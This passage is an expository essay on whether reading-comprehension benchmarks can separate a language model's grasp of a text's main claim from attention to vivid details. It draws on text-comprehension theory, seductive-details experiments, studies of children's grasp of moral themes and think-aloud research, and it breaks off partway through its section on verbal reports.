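# Whether benchmarks can distinguish a language model's grasp of a text's main argument from attention to salient details

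## Main claims, salient details and the problem of reading a score

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a text. People use such models to summarise reports, answer questions about long documents and identify a document's main point. Researchers measure how well a model does this with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of texts and questions with an agreed scoring method. The resulting score, such as 92% correct, is easy to read as a degree of understanding.

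A high score on questions about a text's main point can be a misleading sign that a model has understood it. Writers support their claims with examples, names and figures, some of which are much more memorable than the claim itself. A person or language model that has picked up only these details can still answer many questions correctly, because right answers tend to mention them too. It is difficult to build a test on which grasping the argument and noticing the memorable details lead to different scores.

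The main claim of a text is the single proposition its writer wants the whole text to establish. The main argument is this claim together with the reasons the writer gives for it. A salient detail is an example, name, phrase or opening line that draws more attention than its role in the argument warrants.

### One passage and four statements

The following passage, the flood passage for short, contains all of these.

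> When the river rose at Stanbeck, the baker Joan Pettit paddled a three-tier wedding cake down Mill Street in a borrowed canoe. The cake arrived dry, and the photograph spread across the country. Hardly anyone heard that the sluice gate above the town had jammed that night and come free with eleven minutes to spare. The council filed the engineer's report and told nobody. Towns should publish such near-failures of their flood defences as readily as they report floods. A defence that holds looks sound, however close it came to failing, and engineers elsewhere can fix a weakness only if they hear of it. Two years later a gate of the same make jammed at Oxley, and forty houses flooded.

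Suppose a test-maker wants to know whether a reader has found the main claim, and offers four statements of it:

- Communities ought to make it known when their protection against high water has almost broken down.
- As the baker's canoe shows, a flood brings out people's courage and invention.
- Towns should replace sluice gates of the make that jammed at Stanbeck and Oxley.
- The public would rather look at a charming photograph than hear about a jammed gate.

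Only the statement about making near-failures known is correct, and it shares almost no words with the passage. The others are distractors, or wrong options, each based on a detail, but some are more plausible than others. The statement about courage draws only on the baker. Replacing the gates is a sensible conclusion, and an engineer in a third town might well draw it. But it can't be the main claim, because half the passage would then serve no purpose. The council's silence has no bearing on whether a gate is faulty. The statement about the public is close to something the writer implies, but it is only a step toward the main claim.

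### From sentences to gist

Psychologists have a fairly exact account of how a reader gets from a text's sentences to its main point. Kintsch and van Dijk (1978), in *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production*, start from propositions, units of meaning that consist of a predicate and the things it applies to. An example is (PADDLE, BAKER, CAKE). Propositions that share a referent are linked, and the network of these local links is the microstructure. The macrostructure is the small set of general propositions that states what the whole text says. Three rules derive the macrostructure from the microstructure.

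Deletion removes any proposition that is not needed to interpret a later one, such as the fact that the canoe was borrowed. Generalisation replaces particular cases with a wider class, so the sluice gates become flood defences. Construction replaces a sequence of propositions with a single larger fact of which they are the normal conditions, parts or consequences. Kintsch and van Dijk's example is paying, which is a normal part of shopping. In the flood passage, a gate that jams and comes free with minutes to spare becomes a near-failure, and a report in a drawer and a silent council together become concealment. The reader then keeps applying the rules to their output, with a stricter standard of relevance each time, until one proposition is left that would do as a title.

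The rules alone do not determine what is relevant. Kintsch and van Dijk make relevance depend on a schema, which represents the reader's goals and the conventional form of the text. Someone who reads the stories of the *Decameron* for the plot will come away with a different gist from someone who reads them to learn about the role of women in fourteenth-century Italy. Similarly, a reader who takes the flood passage for an argument looks for a conclusion and its reasons, while one who takes it for a local news item looks for a person, a predicament and an outcome, and reports that a baker saved a cake. Both have used the rules properly. If a reader has only vague goals and the text has no conventional form, Kintsch and van Dijk hold that no theory could predict the result. A test question therefore has to fix the schema ("what does the writer want towns to do?"), or a wrong answer may show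 only that the model took the text for something else.

Kintsch and van Dijk's worked example shows that a text's main claim need not be at the top of its macrostructure. The example is the opening paragraph of a research report, which they break into 46 propositions. After violent encounters between police and the Black Panther Party in 1969, students who belonged to the party complained of constant traffic tickets. All of them had party stickers on their bumpers, and their teacher set up a study to check the complaint. Under the schema of a research report, the middle level of the macrostructure keeps the question of whether the stickers lead to tickets, while the top level keeps only that somebody did an experiment. Nobody writes a report to establish that somebody did an experiment. The main claim is at a level specific enough for a reader to deny it, which here is the middle one.

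The other complication is memory. In the model, a reader works through a text in chunks and carries a few propositions over from each chunk to the next, and every pass gives a proposition another chance of being stored. The bloody encounters in the opening sentence connect to so much of what follows that they get five passes, although the report schema gives them no place in the gist. If each pass gives a chance *r* of later recall, five passes give 1 − (1 − *r*)⁵. Kintsch and van Dijk simulate a recall test with *r* = 0.10, which makes this 0.41, almost the same as the 0.40 for a proposition that belongs to the gist at one level. With their values for a summary (0.01 per pass, and 0.30 for gist), the detail gets 0.05 and the gist proposition 0.30. Whether the two can be told apart by how often they are reproduced therefore depends greatly on the task.

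There is some evidence that the distinction between gist and details is real. When Kintsch and van Dijk fitted the model to students' recall of this paragraph, the parameter for details fell from 0.099 straight after reading to 0.018 three months later, while the one for gist fell only from 0.391 to 0.321. This comes from one paragraph of one report, and the model fitted the immediate recall rather poorly, but the gap is wide.

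Kintsch later recast the theory with three levels of representation: the surface wording, a textbase of locally connected propositions, and a situation model, which is a coherent picture of what the text describes. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2020), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, applied these levels to reading tests for machines. They place macrostructure at the level of the situation model, along with theme and the author's intent, and judged that most datasets of the time did not test that level well. In one of their examples, a princess climbs out of a tower and goes into a forest. A system may be able to answer "Where did the princess wander after escaping?" just by looking for a place name, since the question begins with "where", even though it seems to require linking several events. Such a shortcut produces right answers without using the ability the test is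 meant to measure.

### What stands out and what matters

Reading researchers distinguish how important an idea is from how interesting it is. An idea's importance depends on how it connects with the rest of what the author wants to convey. An idea is interesting if it engages readers, as death, danger, money and romance reliably do. *Relationship Between Interest And Importance Of Text As Rated By College Readers* (Commander and Valeri-Gold, 2001) describes how trained raters scored a passage about the physicist Stephen Hawking. They rated the paragraphs on his search for a unified theory and on black holes high in importance and moderate in interest, and those on his illness and his marriage low in importance and moderate to high in interest. Researchers call details like those in the illness and marriage paragraphs "seductive details" because they are interesting but unimportant to the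 text's point. Experiments have tested whether such details crowd out the main idea for readers.

A detail can be salient because of its position or frequency as well as its interest. The flood passage opens with the canoe and closes with the cake, so a program that copied the first or last sentence would miss the claim in the middle. The passage also mentions the cake twice and near-failures only once. All three cues have some connection with importance, since writers often open with their point and repeat the words that matter to them. A system that relies on such cues can therefore look competent for a long time. In Kintsch and van Dijk's diagrams, the proposition at the top of the network of local links has many connections, but they decline to infer from this that it matters most.

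A story raises a different problem because it may have a message, such as the moral of a fable, but no main claim. If the flood passage were cut down to the baker, the canoe and the dry cake, a reader could still draw the lesson that it helps to use what is at hand, but the remaining text would contain no reason to believe it. Kintsch and van Dijk list the structure of a story and the structure of an argument as separate conventional forms, each with its own categories. A model that can match fables by their morals has shown that it can abstract from characters and props, which is part of finding a main claim, but not that it can tell a conclusion from a premise.

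The everyday term "main idea" covers all of this and more. In *Why Main Idea is Not the Main Idea*, a reply to a teacher, the reading researcher Shanahan (2023) points out that studies and teaching programmes have used the term for topics, themes, central ideas and the idea that a text mentions most often. One study from 1983 counted nine conceptions. The wording of the question also changes what readers answer. Shanahan adds that, across decades of research on human readers, different types of comprehension question have not measured distinct kinds of comprehension. Labelling a set of questions "main idea" therefore does not ensure that the score measures grasp of the main idea specifically.

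### What a score can support

This worry is about construct validity, the degree to which a test score reflects the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so their conclusions depend on how well the test measures the trait.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used 29 expert reviewers to examine how well the makers of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences had established that their benchmarks measure what they are meant to. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured its target, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same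 paper agreed only moderately. Even so, a main-claim benchmark that defined its target, defended the definition and put error bars on its scores would be unusual.

Bean and colleagues recommend measuring separately any other skill that a task happens to require. They also recommend studying the errors and checking whether they correlate with something other than the target ability. If a model's mistakes about main claims are concentrated in texts with a vivid anecdote, the test has measured distraction by the anecdote as well as grasp of the argument. Sugawara and colleagues go further, arguing that the most important aspect of validity for reading tests is the "substantive" one, which requires evidence beyond accuracy that right answers come from the process the test-maker intended.

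Contamination, the presence of test texts or answers in a model's training data, also undermines inferences from a score. If the training data contain a fable with its moral attached, a model can state the moral without using the text it is given. Bean and colleagues expect contamination even where developers act in good faith. They note that models did markedly worse on newly written problems similar to those in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems.

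Porada (2025) raises a related concern in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, a thesis on tests of whether a system can tell which words refer to the same person or thing. Language models did well on the standard benchmarks but often made mistakes when the context changed slightly. The models tested include Llama 3.1, from 2024, and today's models are much stronger, so they may not make the same mistakes. Porada also found that benchmarks meant to measure the same ability ranked the models differently. This finding dates less quickly because it concerns the tests themselves.

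### Splitting a score into grasp, detail and guesswork

One remedy is to sort the items by whether following the salient details leads to the right answer (an aligned item) or a wrong one (a conflict item). The flood passage can supply both. A conflict item could pair the correct statement, about making near-failures known, with the one about the baker's canoe and people's courage. An aligned item could mention the canoe in the correct answer, pairing "Towns should own up to nights like that of the canoe and the cake, when a gate almost failed them" with "Communities ought to spend more on protection against high water".

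Research on image classifiers has made the same division for some years. *Learning from Failure* (2020) distinguishes "bias-aligned" from "bias-conflicting" samples and reports accuracy on the conflicting ones separately, for example on images of handwritten digits in which colour usually predicts the digit.

Suppose that, on a test with two options per item, a model answers a share *p* of the items by grasping the main claim, a share *d* by matching details and a share *g* by guessing, with *p* + *d* + *g* = 1.

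| Source of the answer | Share | Right on aligned items | Right on conflict items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp of the claim | *p* | always | always |
| Matching details | *d* | always | never |
| Guessing | *g* | half the time | half the time |

Adding up the columns gives

aligned accuracy = *p* + *d* + *g*/2

conflict accuracy = *p* + *g*/2

and the difference between them is *d*. On an aligned item the only way to go wrong is an unlucky guess, so *g* is twice the aligned error rate. Take a model that gets 95% of the aligned items and 60% of the conflict items. Then *d* = 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, *g* = 2 × 0.05 = 0.10, and *p* is the remaining 0.55.

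On an ordinary benchmark where nine items in ten happen to be aligned, this model scores 91.5%. A second model that never follows details, but grasps the claim on 83% of items and guesses on the rest, also scores 91.5%, so the overall score doesn't distinguish them. The estimates need a decent number of items. With 200 of each kind, the 95% interval around *d* = 0.35 runs from about 0.28 to 0.42.

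Conflict items alone are not enough either. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) describes a test of emotion recognition that uses video clips in which the words suggest the opposite of the true feeling, as in sarcasm or a polite refusal. Inverting a text-only model's answers scores 94.4% on these clips. The high score is less surprising given that a panel of text-only models had screened the candidates, and only clips whose transcripts most of the panel misread were kept. Still, a system could rank first by always treating the words as misleading. The paper therefore pairs this score with results on 280 clips in which a face or gesture misleads and the words are reliable.

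The same trick would distort *d*. Suppose a share *c* of answers comes from avoiding whatever option mentions the vivid details. Conflict accuracy then rises by *c*, and the difference between the two accuracies becomes *d* − *c*. That difference may be zero even for a model that is always swayed by details, sometimes toward an option and sometimes away from it. The estimate of *p* stays correct, because *p* also equals aligned accuracy plus conflict accuracy minus 1, whatever the value of *c*.

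The method is related to the process dissociation procedure, which Larry Jacoby introduced in 1991 to separate deliberate recollection from a feeling of familiarity. Payne (2005), in *Conceptualizing Control in Social Cognition*, used the procedure on a task in which people see a Black or a white face and then say whether the next picture shows a gun or a tool. The racial stereotype favours the correct response on some trials and the wrong response on others. Payne estimates control as the rate of correct responses on the first kind of trial minus the rate of stereotyped errors on the second, which is algebraically the same as *p*. For the model above, that is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55.

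Payne cautions that an estimate of this kind measures how well someone discriminates but does not identify the process they use. The same caution applies to *p*, which is the share of answers that are right for any reason other than the salient details or luck. It therefore includes answers that are right because of contamination or a clue in the options, such as a right answer that is always the longer one.

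The other assumptions are hard to guarantee. Guesses must fall evenly on both options, which they won't if a model favours the first one listed. The shares must also be the same on both kinds of item, so the aligned texts cannot be simpler than the conflict texts. The obvious safeguard is to make both kinds from one text by editing the details and the argument separately.

The mix of items can also matter. Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, a history of Jacoby's procedure, describes its use on the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that itself names a colour. The estimated influence of the word was 0.56 when word and ink mostly matched and 0.30 when they mostly clashed, while the estimate for colour naming hardly changed. A model could adapt to the mix of items if it sees worked examples first or trains on similar items, but not if it gets each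 item in a fresh conversation.

The longest dispute over Jacoby's procedure, as Balota tells it, has been about whether the two processes operate independently. Critics found that the estimates for them were correlated. Jacoby and a colleague answered that averaging over people or items can produce such correlations by itself. The *p*, *d*, *g* version assumes a little less, because it counts only which source settled each answer, not what the details would have done if grasp had failed. We can still test it with the check Jacoby relied on, which was to change one thing and see whether only one estimate moves. Suppose we replace the baker's canoe with a van that delivers bread a little late. If the *p*, *d*, *g* version is right, *d* should fall and *p* should stay the same. If *p* rises too, the canoe was interfering with the reading as well as attracting stray answers, and the same three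 shares could not describe the language model both with and without it.

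## Experiments on people who mistake details for the main idea

Reading researchers have run experiments like the swap of a canoe for a bread van since the 1980s. They give one group a text with vivid details and another group the same text with duller details or none, then compare what the two groups take away from the rest of the text.

In *Effects of 'Seductive Details' on Macroprocessing and Microprocessing in Adults and Children* (1989), Garner, Gillingham and White had twenty adults read three paragraphs on differences among insects. Each paragraph opened with its main idea. Half of the adults read a version that added one interesting but irrelevant sentence to each paragraph. In the paragraph on insects that live alone or in families, that sentence described the noise a click beetle makes when it turns itself over.

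The adults then wrote down the important information, rated how interesting the text was, and named the most interesting thing in it. They also matched pictures of insects using the differences the text had described. Garner and colleagues treated the written recall as a measure of macroprocessing (getting the gist) and the picture task as a measure of microprocessing (taking in particular facts).

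Readers of the version with the extra sentences wrote down far fewer of the main ideas. In *Inconsistent seduction*, Tislar and Steelman (2021) report that 93% of participants listed every main idea without the extra sentences and 43% did with them. Those percentages are impossible for groups of ten, but they match 28 and 13 of the 30 main ideas that each group could have listed, which is probably what Tislar and Steelman meant. On that reading, adults who saw the extra sentences listed an average of 1.5 fewer of the three main ideas.

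The adults showed no such loss on the picture task. They had apparently taken in the facts about the insects but missed the paragraphs' main points. A benchmark for main claims would need to detect this pattern. With ten readers in each group, though, a moderate loss on the picture task could easily have gone unnoticed. The extra sentences also did not make the text seem more interesting overall.

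A second experiment, with 36 seventh graders, had a different result. It added a version that marked each main idea with italics and the words "It is an important fact that". Students who read this version recalled more main ideas than the rest, but those who read the plain text did no better than those who read the version with seductive details. Recall of main ideas was generally weak, so the details could not have lowered it much.

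### Longer texts or more interesting ones

Three extra sentences also make a short text about a third longer, and readers may do worse simply because they have more to read. Johnston (2002) tried to separate the two effects in *Effects of Seductive and Boring Details on Readers' Comprehension of Explanatory Texts*.

Some of the earlier work could not have done so, because it compared sentences within one text. In *Processing and recall differences among seductive details* (1998), Schraw found that readers spent longer on some seductive details, those that people found less interesting out of context, than on the main ideas, and recalled those details better. Johnston counts this study among those in which seductive details did no harm to memory for the rest of the text, but also says that it did not compare readers who got the details with readers who didn't. If so, it is weak evidence either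 way. Main ideas may be harder to remember just because they are more abstract, so a seductive detail could be the best-remembered sentence in a text without harming memory for the rest.

Johnston wrote one text on how lightning forms and another on the life of a white dwarf star, each about 640 words long. He then made two longer versions of each, with matched word counts, by inserting eight pairs of seductive sentences in one and eight pairs of boring sentences in the other. The seductive pairs were about topics such as danger, death and explosions. In a typical boring pair, readers learned that helium balloons float. Students rated drafts of these sentences for interest on a seven-point scale, giving the seductive ones about 4.7 and the boring ones about 3.6, so the contrast was fairly mild.

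Another 133 students each read one version, a sentence at a time, and wrote down all they could remember. Johnston analysed the results from 122.

| Version | Core content recalled | Reading time per syllable, core sentences near the insertions |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 28% | 362 ms |
| Boring details | 24% | 379 ms |
| Seductive details | 20% | 301 ms |

The eight-point loss is well supported, but the evidence for attributing half of it to length and half to interest is weaker. When Johnston tested whether the differences would hold for new readers, the gap between boring details and none could easily have been chance (p = 0.20), and the gap between seductive and boring details was borderline (p = 0.051). Both gaps were clear when he tested whether they would hold across the propositions in the texts. On balance, interest probably accounts for some of the loss.

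It is less clear that seductive details harm recall of main ideas in particular. Johnston defined main ideas as the steps in the causal chain that ends in a flash of lightning or a dead star, and recall of them fell by about as much as recall of the supporting sentences. His readers also recalled similar shares of the seductive (25%) and boring (21%) sentences he inserted. Most importantly, his texts explain a process rather than argue for a claim. Like the insect paragraphs, they have a macrostructure but no conclusion that a reader could mistake for one of its premises.

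### How large the effect is

Researchers have pooled these experiments in several meta-analyses, which report the effect as *d* or *g*, the difference between the group averages in standard deviations. (This *d* is not the share of answers that come from matching details.) Tislar and Steelman summarise two of them. In Rey's, from 2012, the loss was 0.30 for retention of the material and 0.48 for transfer, which means using the material to solve new problems. A loss of 0.30 would put the average reader of a text with seductive details at about the 38th percentile of those who read it without them.

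The other, by Sundararajan and Adesope in 2020, covered 58 papers and 7,521 participants. It found a loss of 0.37 in studies that measured only retention and 0.41 in those that measured both retention and transfer. Six results from studies of transfer alone showed no significant effect.

These averages cover more than anecdotes in prose. Washington State University's *Seductive details inhibit learning* (2020), an announcement of the Sundararajan and Adesope analysis, gives a cat video and background music as examples of seductive details. For seductive text alone, Rey found a loss of 0.27 for retention and 0.65 for transfer. *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements*, a meta-analysis presented in April 2026, combined 177 effects from 50 studies and found a loss of only 0.16. The loss was largest for comprehension, followed by recall and then transfer, which does not support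 Rey's finding that it is largest for transfer.

Individual studies often fail to find the effect. Of the 39 that Rey reviewed, 11 supported it, 13 had mixed results and 15 did not support it. Tislar and Steelman tried to produce it under tighter control, using a plate tectonics lesson in which the dull and interesting details matched in length and reading level. The interesting details lowered scores only among the half of students who also got a list of learning objectives, which should have helped them ignore the details. Those students averaged 8.8 out of 10 with interesting details, 9.6 with dull ones and 9.4 with none. The average across all conditions was 9.0, which left little room for differences. A benchmark on which most models score above 90% has the same weakness.

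### Three accounts of the damage

Harp and Mayer proposed three explanations in 1998, and most later work tests one or more of them. Seductive details may draw attention away from the important sentences (distraction). They may break the chain of ideas, so that the reader fails to connect the steps (disruption). Or they may activate the wrong background knowledge, so that the reader organises the whole text around the details (diversion). For example, someone reading about how lightning forms may decide that the text is about the harm lightning does, because it keeps mentioning burned swimmers and damaged aircraft.

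The diversion account matters most here because it describes a reader who has the wrong main idea, not just an incomplete memory of the right one. Someone who takes the flood passage for a local news item has been diverted in this way. Harp and Mayer favoured this account because details did more harm at the start of a text, where they could set the reader's expectations, than at the end.

Reading times can partly test these accounts, and *Detrimental Effects of Seductive Details on Multiple Text Inference Generation*, by Johnson, Braasch and Kreuz, sets out the predictions. If details reduce attention, people should spend less time on the main text. If details break coherence, people should slow down on the sentence that follows a detail. The wrong-schema account makes no prediction about reading times.

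The results conflict. In Johnston's study, people read the core sentences faster when the details were seductive, which fits reduced attention, and they spent no longer on seductive details than on boring ones. But the 81 college students in *Verbal ability and the processing of scientific text* slowed down on sentences that came after a seductive detail, which fits broken coherence. Students with high and low verbal ability slowed down equally. Both patterns could be real, since Johnston compared groups and the other study compared sentences within one text.

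Kienitz, Krebs and Eitel (2023), in *Seductive details hamper learning even when they do not disrupt*, tried to block the mechanisms one at a time. In their online experiment, 247 people studied a page on how lightning forms, most of them with five captioned photographs of what lightning does. The researchers told one group in advance that the photographs were irrelevant and would not be on the test, which should prevent diversion. They told another group that the photographs belonged to a separate topic and should be treated separately, which should prevent disruption. A third group saw the photographs without any warning.

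People without a warning judged the photographs more relevant than those who knew they were irrelevant. They also spent more time on the photographs, which was associated with poorer recall. They tried harder to connect the photographs with the text than the group told to keep the two apart, but this effort was associated with better transfer, whereas disruption predicts worse transfer. Kienitz and colleagues conclude that diversion causes the effect. However, both groups with a warning, but not the third group, also saw a red frame around the relevant text, and the frame alone might have directed their attention there.

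The three accounts are hard to separate. Kienitz and colleagues point out that a detail has to attract attention before it can divert or disrupt anything. Johnston derives all three from the limits of working memory. A reader who holds on to a puzzling detail, in case the writer explains it later, has to drop something else. The reader may drop the previous main idea, and then has nothing to connect the next one to and is left with the detail most active in mind.

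### Picking the story with the same lesson

The seductive-detail experiments mostly measure how much people remember. In *Moral Theme Comprehension in Children*, Narvaez, Gleason and colleagues (1999) instead asked readers to choose directly between a text's message and its surface. They tested 50 third graders, 54 fifth graders and 28 university students, whose average ages were about 8.5, 11 and 28.

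Narvaez and colleagues wrote four stories for their study. In one, a girl called Kim pays for petrol while her family is moving house, and the flustered cashier gives her four dollars too much. She thinks about sweets and a doll, then returns the money. The intended message is to be honest even with strangers. The children heard each story on tape while they read along, so that slow reading would not hold them back. The researchers asked the children to think about what the author wanted them to learn about getting along with others, so they knew in advance what kind of message to look for.

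Participants then chose which of four new vignettes had the same message. For Kim's story the options were:

- A girl delivering food to poor families finds a forgotten bag of chocolate, is tempted, and runs back to hand it over.
- A girl on a long drive with her family pays for their meal, and her father asks her to count the change.
- Kim and her brother arrive at their uncle's house, eat a big dinner and play with their cousins.
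- A woman on a long drive stops for petrol earlier than she planned, and is glad she did.

The chocolate vignette is the right answer because it has the same message as the story, although its characters, setting and events are all new. The other vignettes share Kim's actions, Kim herself or the petrol station, but not the message. All four stories provide conflict items of this kind.

| Story | Third graders | Fifth graders | Adults |
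|---|---|---|---|
| Kim (too much change) | 14% | 59% | 100% |
| Jed (duties at home) | 18% | 40% | 75% |
| Malcolm (lying for a friend) | 10% | 48% | 93% |
| California (saving the cattle) | 2% | 35% | 96% |
| All four | 11% | 45% | 91% |

Guessing would give 25%, so the third graders did much worse than chance. They consistently preferred the vignette with the same actions. This was also the most common wrong answer in the older groups, but it was chosen less often with age. Narvaez and colleagues reason that children who found the task too hard would have spread their choices evenly.

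In the *p*, *d*, *g* model from the previous section, accuracy on conflict items with four options is *p* + *g*/4, because a guess succeeds a quarter of the time. If accuracy is 0.11, *g* can be at most 0.44, so *d*, the share of choices that followed the surface, must be at least 0.56. The fifth graders' 45% is much less informative, because it fits both a *d* of 0.55 with no guessing and a *d* of zero with guesses on nearly three-quarters of the items. Narrowing this range would require aligned items too, such as a vignette that shares both Kim's actions and her honesty, set against others that share neither.

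Participants also tried to pick the two correct messages from a list of seven or eight. Third graders did better than chance on this task. For Kim's story, which had seven options, 22% of them picked both correct messages, compared with 59% of fifth graders and 93% of adults. Random picking would succeed about 5% of the time. Most of the wrong messages reflected simpler moral reasoning, such as a warning that Kim might get caught, and none copied the story's events. The same children can therefore appear to understand a story somewhat on one test and not at all on another, depending on the wrong answers.

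To check whether the younger children were just poorer readers, Narvaez and colleagues asked ten true-or-false questions about each story, covering facts and simple inferences, and adjusted the theme scores for the answers. The age differences shrank but remained large. Among the children, the gap between the grades also remained after a further adjustment for standardised tests of reading and vocabulary. These adjustments are incomplete, because an imperfect measure of reading removes only part of a real difference in reading skill, but the remaining gap is so wide that leftover differences in reading are unlikely to explain all of it.

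### Asking children to explain

Younger children have even more trouble. Walker and Lombrozo (2017), in *Explaining the moral of the story*, describe a study in which five-year-olds watched a television programme about a three-legged dog that the other characters first fear and then accept. Asked for the lesson, children said things like "You should be kind to three-legged dogs." This lesson fits the story, but it keeps a detail that the writer meant as one example of something wider. A marker who looks only for kindness would give the answer full credit.

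Walker and Lombrozo tested whether children this young could do better with a little help. In their first experiment, 48 children aged five and six listened to a picture book with a moral, such as one about a town that learns to be nice to a boy who looks different. The experimenter stopped halfway through and again at the end, and asked half of the children to explain what had happened in the story and the other half only to report it. All of the children then answered memory questions, chose a matching vignette, chose between the moral and a striking surface feature, and named the most important thing they had learned.

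Across two experiments, children who explained were better at ignoring surface details and applying the moral to new situations. In some cases, explaining helped more than being told the moral. Nobody trained or corrected these children, so part of the usual failure must come from what children do unprompted rather than from a lack of ability. Having a model explain a text before answering may therefore change what a benchmark measures.

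Walker and Lombrozo also warn that it is circular to credit a child's success to "deeper" processing when the success is the only evidence of depth. They avoid this by manipulating whether children explain. However, they write that the third graders in Narvaez and colleagues' study performed "at chance", when those children chose the right vignette only 11% of the time, much less often than chance. Rather than guessing, children who score that low have a definite but mistaken idea of which story matches.

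### Weaker readers and harder texts

Older students show a similar preference when they write summaries. In a 1984 study of eighth graders, Winograd found that poor readers understood what a summary was for but differed from good readers and adults over which sentences were important. The poor readers tended to choose sentences that interested them personally, including ones rich in visual detail. In a 1983 study, Brown and Day analysed summaries using a scheme based on Kintsch and van Dijk's rules. They found that even fifth graders were good at deleting trivial and repeated material, but that stating a main idea the text never puts into words was much harder, and many college students failed to do it. A student can therefore write a short, tidy summary by deletion alone, without working out the main idea.

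Whether readers find a story's message depends on the story as well as the reader. Fifth graders in the Narvaez study did far better on Kim's story than on the one about the cattle. Jed's story was the easiest of the four for third graders but the hardest for adults. Each story had its own set of vignettes, so some of this variation may come from differences in the wrong answers. But Narvaez and colleagues also cite evidence that children find themes more easily in realistic stories than in fantasy, and that experts work out the main idea automatically more often when they know the topic. Four stories are too few to measure how well a child or a model finds messages in general.

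### Not grasping the point and not remembering it

Free recall cannot show why someone leaves out the main idea. They may never have grasped it or may have forgotten it. They may also remember it without realising that it was important, which Tislar and Steelman suggest could have happened in studies like Garner's. Narvaez and colleagues admit a similar limit to their own test. To choose the right vignette, a child has to pick up the message, remember it, put it into words, generalise it and apply it to a new case, and the results do not show which step fails.

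Recognition tests don't require readers to produce the main idea. In Johnston's second experiment, readers only had to say whether given sentences had been in the text, and those who had read a version with inserted details were less accurate, so at least some of the harm is to memory itself. Transfer tests, which ask people to apply what they read, are better evidence of understanding, but only alongside a memory test, since people can't apply what they have forgotten. Tislar and Steelman describe a set of 2008 experiments that used both. People who saw highly interesting details recalled as much as people who saw dull ones but did worse at applying it, which points to a failure of understanding more than of memory.

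The simplest way to rule out forgetting is to leave the text in front of the reader. A reader who can find the sentence about publishing near-failures in the flood passage, but still says the passage is about the baker, has misjudged what matters. Language models also usually have the whole text in their input when they take benchmarks, so evidence on how people judge importance is a better guide to testing them than evidence on how much people recall.

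## Think-aloud protocols, interviews and self-reports

The most direct way to find out what a reader considers important is to ask. In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking as they read, and researchers analyse the transcripts, called protocols. An interviewer can also ask people afterwards what a text said and how they worked it out. Language models readily produce both kinds of account, since many write out their reasoning before they answer and almost all will explain an answer on request. Psychologists have argued for a century about how far to believe such reports from people, and their reliability depends heavily on what the person is reporting.

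### How a think-aloud study works

Think-aloud studies differ considerably in how and how often they prompt readers. In *Using think-aloud methods to investigate inter- and intra-individual differences in reading processes*, van den Broek (2026) describes studies from his own laboratory in which readers say what comes to mind after every sentence. Several raters then sort the remarks into categories the researchers chose in advance and settle disagreements by discussion.

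The table applies some of his categories to invented remarks about one sentence of the flood passage, "The council filed the engineer's report and told nobody."

| Category | What the reader does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Restates the sentence | "So they kept quiet about it." |
| Connecting inference | Explains it from the sentence before | "That's why hardly anyone heard about the gate." |
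| Reinstatement | Brings back something from further up | "Everybody saw the cake, though." |
| Elaborative inference | Explains it from general knowledge | "Councils hate to look careless." |
| Prediction | Says what will come next | "I bet a gate jams again." |
| Association | Adds something that doesn't help explain the text | "It rained at my cousin's wedding." |
| Monitoring | Comments on their own understanding | "I'm not sure what a sluice gate is." |

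These categories describe what a reader does with the current sentence, not whether the reader has found the main claim. Someone could make all seven kinds of remark and still finish believing that the passage is about a baker, so a researcher interested in the main claim has to check separately whether the reader found it.

The number of remarks a reader makes is also a poor measure of their quality. Van den Broek reports that, across several studies of schoolchildren, good and struggling readers made much the same kinds of remark, but the struggling readers' inferences were more often wrong or inconsistent with the text. Some struggling readers mostly repeated or reworded each sentence, while others drew on their own knowledge as often as good readers did but made more mistakes in doing so. A marker who rewards explanations for containing many inferences would give this second group high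 marks, and could make the same mistake with a fluent language model.

### When to believe a verbal report

The standard work on the subject is *Protocol Analysis*, which the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon published in 1984 and revised in 1993. *Verbal Protocols of Reading* (Pressley and Afflerbach, 1995) sets out its argument. People can report what is in their short-term memory, the small amount of information they are currently attending to. They can often report what was there a few moments earlier, but their reports become more doubtful as time passes.

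If someone adding 1,045 and 2,764 in their head says "9, 0, 8, 3" as they go, and then "3,809", Ericsson and Simon would believe them, because they are saying the result of each step as it appears. If the person says that they are adding the columns from right to left and keeping track of the carried digits, they are describing the process, which is acceptable but less certain. If they say that they do it this way because they learned it at school, they are interpreting their own behaviour, which Ericsson and Simon preferred to leave to the researcher.

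Questions that begin with "why" are especially risky because people tend to come up with a reason even if they had none in mind when they acted. According to Pressley and Afflerbach, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson were objecting to such explanations in their famous 1977 critique of verbal reports, and accepted that people can report what they are currently thinking about. Having to explain can also change how people do the rest of a task, whereas voicing their thoughts mostly just slows them down.

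Reading fits these conditions less well than arithmetic. Skilled readers do much of the work automatically, too quickly for the steps to register in short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon expected people thinking aloud over an easy text to do little more than read it out. Pressley and Afflerbach considered this too pessimistic, and used 38 studies to compile a long list of things that readers do consciously. Many of those studies broke the rules, however, often by asking readers to name their strategies and say why they were using them.

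One of the 38 was Peter Afflerbach's own 1990 study of how expert readers arrive at a main idea. Four doctoral students in anthropology and four in chemistry read the 600-word introductions to two journal articles, one from each field. Sometimes a reader had the main idea at once, with no steps to report, and this happened more often in a familiar field. At other times the reader drafted a statement of the main idea and then revised it. Eight people and two texts are too few to establish how often experts in general do either, but the pattern is a problem for anyone who relies on protocols, because the readers who find the main idea most easily leave the least evidence of how they did it.

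### Saying more without understanding more

What people say while reading can change a great deal without a clear change in what they understand from a text. In *The Influence of Reading Purpose on Inference Generation and Comprehension in Reading*, Narvaez, van den Broek and Barron Ruiz (1999) asked one group of undergraduates to imagine they were studying and another to imagine they were reading for pleasure. All twenty participants then thought aloud while reading a magazine article about the extinction of the dinosaurs and a short story about a hotel bellboy.

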